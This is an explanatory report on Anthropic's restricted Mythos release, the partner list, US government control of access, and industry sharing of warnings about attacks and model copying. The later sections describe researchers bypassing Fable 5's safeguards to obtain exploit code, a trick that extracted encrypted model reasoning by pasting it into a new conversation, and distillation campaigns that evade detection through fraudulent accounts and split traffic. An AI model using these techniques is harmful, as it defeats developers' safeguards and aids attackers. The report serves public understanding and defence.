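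It explains the list as a whole less well. The list includes Apple, which appears in none of the deals above, and the Linux Foundation, which has no computing capacity to sell. SpaceXAI is the hardest case in the other direction, because it sells Anthropic computing capacity but isn't on the list. At full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month. Over a year, that would exceed the average annual minimum it owes the three clouds combined. The first SpaceXAI contract dates from May, so it has no bearing on SpaceXAI's absence in April, but Anthropic has not announced SpaceXAI as a Glasswing partner since then.

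Apple and Meta both run software that billions of people use, and neither appears among Anthropic's main financiers. Apple's inclusion suggests that a financial tie was not necessary, but running widely used software was apparently not enough, since Meta was not on the list. Rivalry may have counted against Meta, which trains models that compete with Claude and had no financial tie to offset this, whereas Apple's main business is phones and computers. Two companies are too few to confirm this explanation, and Meta might have declined an offer.

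The published terms that Zinner and Rijo describe don't make investment or computing power conditional on access to Mythos. But Anthropic withheld large parts of the contracts, including prices per group of chips and the revenue targets tied to Google's funding.

### What a competing host can do with the model

For participants to use Mythos Preview through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft's Foundry, a working copy of the model's weights has to be in the cloud host's data centres. Encryption and contracts can limit who at the host may read the weights, but the public can't check which limits apply. Rijo's inventory of the 33 exhibits in Anthropic's October filing lists financing agreements, leases and a credit agreement, but no contract on how a host must handle the model.

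EconoTimes reported that the cloud marketplace bills the customer, takes a fee, and passes the rest to Anthropic. According to Futurum, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and books the cloud's share as a sales and marketing cost. A host that sends the bills presumably knows who is buying Claude and how much they use, so Google can track each customer's demand for a competitor to Gemini without reading their prompts.

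Anthropic warned investors that its hosts could "prioritize their own compute needs" and "gain insight" into its business that might shape their own strategies, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The first risk is more immediate, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft need chips for their own AI products and choose whose work goes first when chips run short.

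The hosts also helped control access. AWS offered Mythos Preview in one region, Northern Virginia, to organisations on an initial allow-list, and its account staff contacted them. AWS said that it and Anthropic were taking a cautious approach to the release together, but did not say which of them drew up the list. AWS may have had some say in which of its customers received a competitor's best model, or it may only have passed on the invitations.

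A host's power is limited. It earns the promised money only as it delivers capacity, and Amazon and Google have no ordinary voting rights in Anthropic. Anthropic has spent years building software to move its work between different companies' chips. It has also begun leasing data centres through other partners, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Forlini reports that the aim is partly to reduce dependence on competitors.

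Amazon has additional leverage because Anthropic owes it $6.2 billion in interest-free loans. Zinner explains that when the loans fall due, Amazon may recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under some commercial agreements. SpaceXAI's leverage is more direct. Once the initial periods end, it can also cancel on 90 days' notice, which would give Anthropic three months to replace a very large amount of computing power. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors found an earlier, smaller version of the deal in SpaceX's prospectus, at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029.

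### What partners gained over everyone else

Partners mainly gained time. Many had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public knew of Glasswing, and Fable 5 came out two months after that. Their head start was longer for security work, since Fable 5 blocks much of it. A security company that Anthropic did not admit during the spring or summer could not apply for direct access to a Mythos model until October 6, six months after Glasswing launched.

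Security companies had particular reason to want access. Fortune revealed the model's existence in March, after Anthropic accidentally left a draft blog post where outsiders could read it. Shares in seven security companies then fell by between 5% and 11%, as investors worried that such models would replace the companies' products. Two of the seven, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, became launch partners in April. The other five, Zscaler, SentinelOne, Okta, Netskope and Tenable, were not on the list. The two partners could now tell customers that they were working with the model, an advantage the other five lacked, at least in public.

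Because Google also trains models, it gained the chance to see how a competitor's strongest system performed on Google's own code, which is better evidence than a published test score. Its engineers could use what they learned to decide where Gemini most needed to improve, even without training on Claude's output. How much they learned is unknown.

### Publicity

OpenAI's Sam Altman made the best-known accusation two weeks after the launch, when he told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that Anthropic's approach was "clearly incredible marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him comparing it to announcing that a bomb is about to fall on someone and adding, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Altman also suggested that some people in the industry use safety to justify limiting AI to fewer people, and promised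 that OpenAI would lean towards broader release. Bruce Schneier, who doesn't sell a rival model, made a similar complaint about publicity.

Anthropic promised its partners $100 million in free credits, the same sum as in Altman's joke, so their initial access is free. They pay once the credits run out, though, and a free trial is an ordinary way to win customers.

OpenAI weakened the accusation by restricting its own security models through Daybreak within months. Either it came to believe that such models were dangerous, or it noticed that restricting them was good for business. Concern about danger seems the more likely reason, given that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", but a business motive would also explain why it copied the scheme so closely.

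Anthropic's sales rose after it announced Glasswing, but they were already rising very fast, so the increase is weak evidence that publicity was the purpose. *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists annualised revenue above $30 billion on April 6, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Most of that growth came before Glasswing. Some of it might still be due to Mythos, because the apparently accidental leak in March had already drawn a good deal of attention to the model. But The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes the surge in demand to Claude Code and Cowork, two products that anyone could buy.

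Anthropic does not appear to have answered Altman directly. The closest it has come is an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI". He wants compulsory testing of frontier models and a legal power to block or reverse the release of those that fail. A company that only wanted attention would have little reason to ask for a power that regulators could use against its own products. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* anticipated critics' reply that strict rules could lock in Anthropic's dominance, because a large company can afford tests that a small one can't.

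Anthropic has also repeated its warnings in its share listing document, where they are less useful for selling. The company told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. This is limited evidence that the company is sincere, since lawyers include a wide range of possible dangers in such documents to protect the company from later lawsuits.

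Some outside observers accept the warnings but are interested mainly in the business. Stratechery, for instance, tried Fable 5 and found the cautious release justified. Its article *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* also notes that users apparently got around the model's safeguards soon after it came out. Publicity does little to explain why Anthropic included Google. Anthropic certainly benefited from the publicity and must have foreseen it, but it could have drawn the same headlines by giving Mythos Preview only to banks and hospitals.

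### Scarcity

Anthropic was short of computing power in the spring of 2026. It had not expected so much demand and was scrambling for capacity from SpaceX, Google and others, according to The Information. It might therefore have been unable to offer its largest model to everyone, whatever its view of the risk from hackers.

The timing and the spending figures suggest that Anthropic would have struggled to supply a wide release in April. It limited access to the model that month, began signing contracts with SpaceX in May and released Fable 5 to the public in June. In the third quarter, the first full one after that release, its bill for computing and infrastructure rose by about 77% to $9.86 billion, while revenue rose by about 47%. The bill includes the cost of training new models, so Fable 5 can't account for all of it.

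Anthropic could be short of computing and still afford to give away the Glasswing credits. The $100 million in credits was less than 2% of the $5.6 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the second quarter alone, and the credits cost Anthropic less than $100 million to provide because that figure is based on the selling price.

Scarcity can't explain why Anthropic kept restricting the model's use for security work after more capacity arrived. By then it sold the general model to anyone, but it still vetted those who applied to use it for security. A firm that only lacked chips would have raised its prices or limited usage instead. Scarcity probably made the limited release easier to choose, since Anthropic gave up fewer sales than it would have with chips to spare.

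### Copying

A company that distils a public model without permission can spread its requests over many accounts. Anthropic gave access to about 50 known organisations, so it could more easily notice a strange pattern and trace it to one of them. A limited release should therefore make copying harder for outsiders, including the Chinese developers that Anthropic has accused of unauthorised distillation.

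Anthropic clearly worried that competitors would use its models to catch up. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 does not answer requests related to distillation, and it gives deliberately worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI. The second restriction hinders Anthropic's competitors, but it could also have a safety purpose, because Amodei counts automated AI research among the dangers that governments should test for.

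But these restrictions came with a public release only two months after the limited one. If copying had been the main concern, Anthropic would probably have kept access limited for longer, because filters stop only the requests they detect.

The choice of partners is even harder to reconcile with a fear of copying. *Behold Mythos!* describes Mythos 5 as identical to Fable 5 apart from these restrictions. If so, the organisations with direct access to Mythos 5 can use its full ability to answer questions about building frontier models. Google is one of the few companies with the staff and chips to make good use of the answers.

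## Who is left out, and the US government's part in deciding

Anthropic chose the first organisations to use Mythos Preview, but US officials soon had a say in who got access next. Within twelve weeks of the April launch, they had opposed an expansion of Glasswing, imposed controls that took two Anthropic models offline, and begun approving OpenAI's customers one by one.

### Anthropic's talks with officials

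Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos Preview's uses in attack and defence before releasing it outside the company. An unnamed company official told the Miami Herald that the talks included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models.

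Officials also spoke to Anthropic's competitors. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*, citing CNBC, reports that Amodei was on a call with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and the heads of Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and xAI were not on the list of launch partners, but their chief executives may have heard about the danger before the public did.

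The government was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. Talks over how the Pentagon could use Claude in classified settings had broken down earlier in the year, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, a term it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Other agencies wanted Mythos anyway. According to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), the White House budget office told them in April it was looking into whether they could use it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that Amodei went to the White House on April 17 for a meeting that officials called "productive and constructive". By the end of the month, the National Security Agency (NSA) was among the roughly 50 organisations with access.

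### Opposition to wider access

Anthropic then proposed to admit about 70 more companies, for a total of around 120. The White House told Anthropic it opposed the plan, the Wall Street Journal reported on April 29. Officials worried about both security and computing power. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, and others believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. If they were right, each new company would have competed with government agencies for the same chips.

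Anthropic replied in a statement to Axios that "compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). The company was scrambling for chips that spring, but the statement could still be true, because 70 more security teams would have used little capacity compared with Anthropic's ordinary customers.

The White House's objection did not last. On June 2, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations, twice as many as the White House had opposed adding five weeks earlier. Trump signed an executive order on frontier models the same day, and Anthropic says it worked closely with officials as they developed the order's approach. The timing suggests the two sides had reached some understanding about access, but neither has published one.

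### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners on June 9. Three days later, the Commerce Department required the company to get a licence before sharing either model with any foreign national anywhere. US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the requirement covered a German engineer in California as well as a bank in Frankfurt. In the letter imposing the requirement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a rule about technology that foreign military intelligence might use, according to HEAL Security.

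Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. American companies that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software also lost access.

The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which is Anthropic's investor, cloud host and competitor. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration.

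If those tests are right, the controls blocked something that attackers could already get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, and it is also the source for the statement that CAISI's researchers found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

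On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Lutnick lifted the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research.

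The government kept some influence after its legal order ended. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that it was still coordinating with officials to restore Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners, American and foreign.

There is no sign of a US-only rule since then. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 in July. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. That limit is based on the kind of work an organisation does, as are the main entry conditions Anthropic set in October. But Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for Anthropic's highest tier, which could make entry harder for a foreign power company than for an American one.

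### GPT-5.6 and its twenty companies

While the controls on Anthropic were still in place, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

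The limited release began on June 26 with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the launch, but had not expected the government to approve customers individually.

OpenAI's public and private accounts of the arrangement differ. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), the company described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds as if OpenAI was informing the government only as a courtesy. According to Quartz (2026), Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The memo is probably more accurate, since Altman had less reason to be diplomatic with employees.

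OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and no public order required it. But the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's best models offline two weeks earlier, so refusing would have been obviously risky. OpenAI also objected openly to making the process permanent. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* quotes the company's complaint that such limits keep the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and foreign partners.

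The restriction on GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, until OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9. Most regulation lasts longer, but Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days when the government intervened.

### The executive order's 30-day review

Trump's June 2 order was supposed to create a regular process for such decisions. An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model. Trump planned to sign that draft on May 21 but abruptly rejected it after speaking to Sacks, according to Politico, as cited in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. He said it might weaken American companies' lead over China. The final version allows 30 days.

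The official text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out this procedure:

1. The NSA's director decides whether a model's hacking ability passes a classified threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

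In the text, the 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait much longer. News reports often describe them instead as a review before public release. The third step also gives officials a regular part in choosing partners, which Anthropic did largely by itself in April.

All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department used a separate law to require a licence. A developer that takes part in the review therefore has no guarantee that the government won't restrict the model afterwards.

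Officials finished the detailed framework in early August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. They presented it to those three, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on August 4 but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that attendees could not photograph the document and were relying largely on memory. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that although the framework was unclassified, the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone. It was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

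Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended. The framework covers closed-weight models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. This could be expensive for a company that uses its newest model to write code and do research, and it gives developers a reason to use less than the full 30 days.

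### What CAISI tests

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests models before and after release, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, 2026, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. This lets testers measure what a model could do if someone later got around its safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings.

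Five large developers had security testing agreements with CAISI by June 24. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May. *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) reported that Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement on June 24, and that the administration was pressing it to sign.

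These agreements are voluntary, and CAISI's official duties do not include deciding who gets a model. CAISI focuses on demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. The NSA decides which models the executive order covers, and the Commerce Secretary, not CAISI, signed the June export controls.

In the autumn, the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Its staff have also begun reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about its independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Developers give CAISSI unreleased models partly because they expect technical staff to test them. They might share less if they thought political staff would see the results first.

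### Who had to wait

Most organisations that depend on vulnerable software took no part in these talks. The table shows Glasswing's first named partners and what changed later.

| Group | At the April launch | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller security firms | Only large firms on the list | Open applications from October |
| Open-source maintainers | The Linux Foundation and some maintainers of critical software | Free scans on request from October |
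| Hospitals and utilities | None on the list | Some invited in June |
| Banks | Only JPMorganChase on the list | Open applications from October |
| Foreign governments | UK institute admitted, EU cybersecurity agency left out | EU agency and NATO reportedly admitted in June |

The European Union's complaint had the clearest result. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was not in Glasswing at launch, although the UK's AI Security Institute had access. According to SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*, the European Commission had to negotiate for weeks because no EU law obliged Anthropic to admit the agency. ENISA reportedly gained access when Anthropic expanded the programme to more than 15 countries in June. Ten days later, the US export controls showed that the US government could take such access away without consulting the EU.

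The June expansion partly remedied the exclusion of hospitals and utilities. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* noted that it brought in industries with little representation in the first group. But Anthropic chose mainly by how much damage an attack could do, which favours large organisations over rural hospitals. The executive order gave agencies 30 days to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", a phrase that leaves officials free to offer them something weaker.

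On the day of the April launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell privately warned the heads of five large US banks, including Citigroup and Wells Fargo, about the model. Smaller banks and foreign banks were not at the meeting. The five banks got no written account of the warning. In *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in Notice & Comment, the law student Ovais Rehman Shah points out that if hackers later broke into one of them, shareholders could sue its directors for ignoring the warning, and nobody could prove what the officials had said. Shah wants regulators to give attendees a confidential written summary and to invite energy and healthcare companies as well.

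Smaller AI developers have made a similar complaint about the August framework, with less success. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported their fear that customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval. The framework leaves out open-weight models, which spares their developers a review but also denies them that apparent approval. Firms that don't know the terms may not volunteer, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The framework also doesn't make clear whether foreign governments can count as trusted partners, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August.

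### Whether a company should choose

Whoever picks the partners decides whose software gets protected before attackers have similar tools. In April, Anthropic made that choice for hospitals, banks and governments that had no vote in the company and nowhere obvious to appeal. It also had financial ties to several of the partners it picked. Even if every choice was sensible, critics can object that a private firm should not hold this power over public services.

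The delay can also harm those left out. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) warned that software covered by Glasswing would be at risk for less time, and all other software for longer. Attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, then look for the same flaw in other products. The warning applies mainly to proprietary software whose maker has no access to the model, since anyone can install patches to open-source code.

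Defenders of limited release reply that a model open to every hospital would also be open to criminals. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* adds that a wider release of Mythos would have made its abilities easier for competitors to copy. A senior White House official has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Fable after its public release, which is some evidence for this.

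This reply justifies keeping the number of users small, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should choose them, since a public agency could keep an equally short list. It also gets weaker with time, because once attackers can use a comparable model from another developer, keeping a water company waiting protects nobody. And it doesn't justify withholding repairs, which Anthropic can supply without giving anyone direct access to the model.

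Anthropic has also proposed handing Glasswing's work to an independent body that would include public-sector organisations. This would answer the objection if the body could choose partners and overrule the company. But in June, Tech Jack Solutions described the change as a medium-term plan with no timetable. In October, Anthropic still ran admissions itself, and the government helped review only the highest tier.

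If the US government decided who gets access, the decision would be more accountable to American voters, but not to foreign hospitals or banks. The government has also been no more open than Anthropic about how it decides. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the executive order sets no public criteria for trusted partners and lets the NSA both write and apply the test for covered models. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models and that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A water company that did not get a place could then check whether the government had followed its own rules, though published criteria would not create more places.

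## Sharing warnings about attacks and model copying

A developer that warns its rivals about an attack gives up much less than one that lends them a model. The main channel for such warnings is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta and OpenAI were not on Glasswing's launch list, so the FMF connects some rivals that Anthropic's limited release did not. Just Security points out that SpaceXAI and smaller developers are not members.

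### What the members agreed to share

In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it had spent the previous year working out with the companies' experts and lawyers what they could share and what legal protection they needed. The agreement is meant for a narrow set of risks to national security and public safety, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and only members receive the information.

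The agreement has three categories. The examples below are illustrations based on the Forum's own.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety or security | A jailbreak that works on several companies' models |
| Threats | Attempts to get into a model without permission or to manipulate it | The network addresses that a group of attackers uses |
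| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | A new model that gives real help with making a biological weapon |

Companies probably find the third category, warnings about dangerous abilities, the hardest to share, because such warnings can reveal to competitors what an unreleased model can do. A jailbreak warning, by contrast, reveals a weakness that outsiders may find anyway.

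### How a warning travels

The Forum has not published its procedure, but its public statements suggest roughly these steps:

1. Researchers at one company find a problem, such as a jailbreak, that could affect other companies' models.
2. The company checks that the agreement covers it. Lawyers probably take part, because in-house counsel are reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts at a competitor directly.
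3. The company sends the details through the Forum's private channel.
4. The other members test their own models and decide separately what to fix.

The Forum tried a simpler version before the agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum made sure the right researchers at the other companies heard about them.

This sharing is separate from incident reporting, in which a company must notify a public authority of an accident or attack by a deadline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a government workshop, states that the Forum has no part in mandatory reporting and advises against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report. That is sensible, since a company would send fewer warnings if it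 had to notify a regulator each time it warned a rival. But it also means that all six Forum members could know about a serious flaw before any regulator does.

### What the members have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 is its only general account of the results. It reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, requests that could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members next, starting with other frontier developers.

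The update does not give the number of warnings or name the senders, and it includes no example of a flaw that a member fixed because of a competitor's warning. A company could belong to the Forum, receive everything and contribute nothing, and outsiders could not tell. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, advised Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that sharing channels should favour useful signals over volume. This is a fair reason not to judge the Forum by the number of warnings, but the Forum could still publish an old case with the names removed.

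The most specific public case so far comes from OpenAI. In July 2026 it noticed people trying to extract what it calls protected reasoning, the internal record a model keeps as it works through a task. OpenAI encrypts this record and leaves it out of the final answer because it can help others reproduce the model's abilities, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. Without breaking the encryption, the attackers copied the encrypted text from one conversation into another and got the model to write it out in plain words.

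*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. That is about four prompts per user, which would not look odd on any single account. By July 28, when OpenAI stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

OpenAI fixed the flaw, warned that other developers' models had it too, and shared information about the incident with the Forum. A shared channel is most useful for this sort of warning, because a competitor that had never heard of the trick would not know to search its logs for it. But a warning's timing matters as much as its content. OpenAI told the public on September 30, two months after it stopped the attack, and Johnson gives no date for the warning to the Forum. If members also waited two months for it, the attackers had plenty of time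 to try the same attack on them.

### How copying campaigns work

The July campaign appears to have been adversarial distillation, which is a hard test for the Forum because the attackers look like customers. A company that distils a rival's model sends ordinary requests and gets ordinary answers, so it doesn't leave the signs of a break-in that a network intruder would. It breaks the rules only in how it got the account and what it does with the answers.

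Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers reach it through services that resell access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how these services run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, the service replaced it with a new one.

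The copiers then send many variations of a prompt aimed at one skill, such as analysing data. Each prompt looks harmless alone, but tens of thousands of them from hundreds of coordinated accounts look like an attempt to build a training set. Some copiers train their own model directly on the answers. Others use the stronger model to write practice tasks for their own model or to grade its attempts.

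In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI reported in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that the copiers avoid detection by deliberately spreading their requests over several developers, cloud platforms and resellers, and switch routes automatically when one of these blocks them. Suppose a reseller sends some requests to Claude directly, some to Claude through Amazon's cloud, and the rest to GPT and Gemini. Anthropic, Amazon, OpenAI and Google then each hold part of the record, and each part may be too small to stand out.

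The companies could match their records without handing over customers' conversations. Just Security cites a proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the companies share account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two companies can tell that they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. But an ordinary hash changes completely if one word changes, so comparing hashes would miss the variations these campaigns use. Patterns of behaviour are probably more useful, but they reveal more about a company's customers.

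Some copying gives a developer nothing to match against shared warnings. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported that Chinese firms can also buy conversations that other people have had with American models. The developer's logs then show only the original customer's ordinary work.

### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic published the most detailed figures. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it accused Alibaba of running a larger campaign between April 22 and June 5, with almost 25,000 accounts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, a Washington think tank that works on technology competition, compiles the disclosures.

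| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic believes it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

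DeepSeek, the best known of the four, accounts for well under 1% of the total. MiniMax's campaign was the most revealing because Anthropic detected it before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns with "high confidence", using network addresses, payment and account data, and in some cases help from other companies that had seen the same actors. It matched some of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check this, and SCSP warns that all the figures are allegations by the provider.

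OpenAI and Google had made similar complaints earlier in February. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Google reported one campaign that sent Gemini over 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. That figure covers a single campaign, so it is not really comparable with DeepSeek's total exchanges with Claude, which were higher.

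The US government then took up the complaint. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused actors based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo on April 23. Kratsios later said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop its Kimi K3 model. In September the security agencies repeated this and also accused StepFun and Z.AI. If they are right, the filters meant to stop Fable 5 from helping with distillation did not work well enough.

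The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. This may only be careless drafting, and it doesn't affect the claim about Kimi K3, but it is a reason not to treat every entry in the advisory as established.

Most of the public replies have come from the Chinese government, not the accused companies. Its embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. When the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter abroad, TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reported that the embassy had also said Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property. In September, China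 warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, Martindale reported.

The US agencies object to coordinated extraction, misused accounts and efforts to get round developers' controls, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Neither they nor Anthropic object to distillation itself. The embassy's general denials don't address Anthropic's specific claims about accounts and staff. But OpenAI, citing security, published no technical evidence for its claim that people working for Moonshot were responsible for a "core cluster" of the July activity.

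### Detecting and countering

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three largest American developers had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation.

Two months later, Meserole gave Congress a more modest account. In spoken testimony quoted by Just Security, he said members had to be "fairly conservative" even in discussing how to identify distillation because of antitrust law. He said they "have not had a conversation" about how to counter it, for the same reason.

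The two accounts are compatible. Bloomberg's sources spoke of detecting copying, and Meserole agrees that members had discussed this. Members can identify a copying campaign by comparing signs of it. Countering it together could mean agreeing to ban the same customers, require the same proof of identity or delay releases. Competitors take a greater legal risk when they agree on whom to serve than when they compare signs of copying.

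In practice the two overlap. If Anthropic tells OpenAI which network addresses a reseller uses, OpenAI can block them the same day without discussing it with anyone. The members may therefore have countered some campaigns by acting separately on shared information, without having the conversation that Meserole said they had avoided.

The two accounts still differ in tone, with Bloomberg describing a joint effort to clamp down and Meserole describing companies that were nervous about talking. This is perhaps partly because the companies also share information outside the Forum. Anthropic wrote in February that it was passing technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. Meserole may not know about everything that two companies share with each other. He also had a reason to stress the obstacles, since his written testimony asked for clearer guidance on what the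 law allows, above all on distillation.

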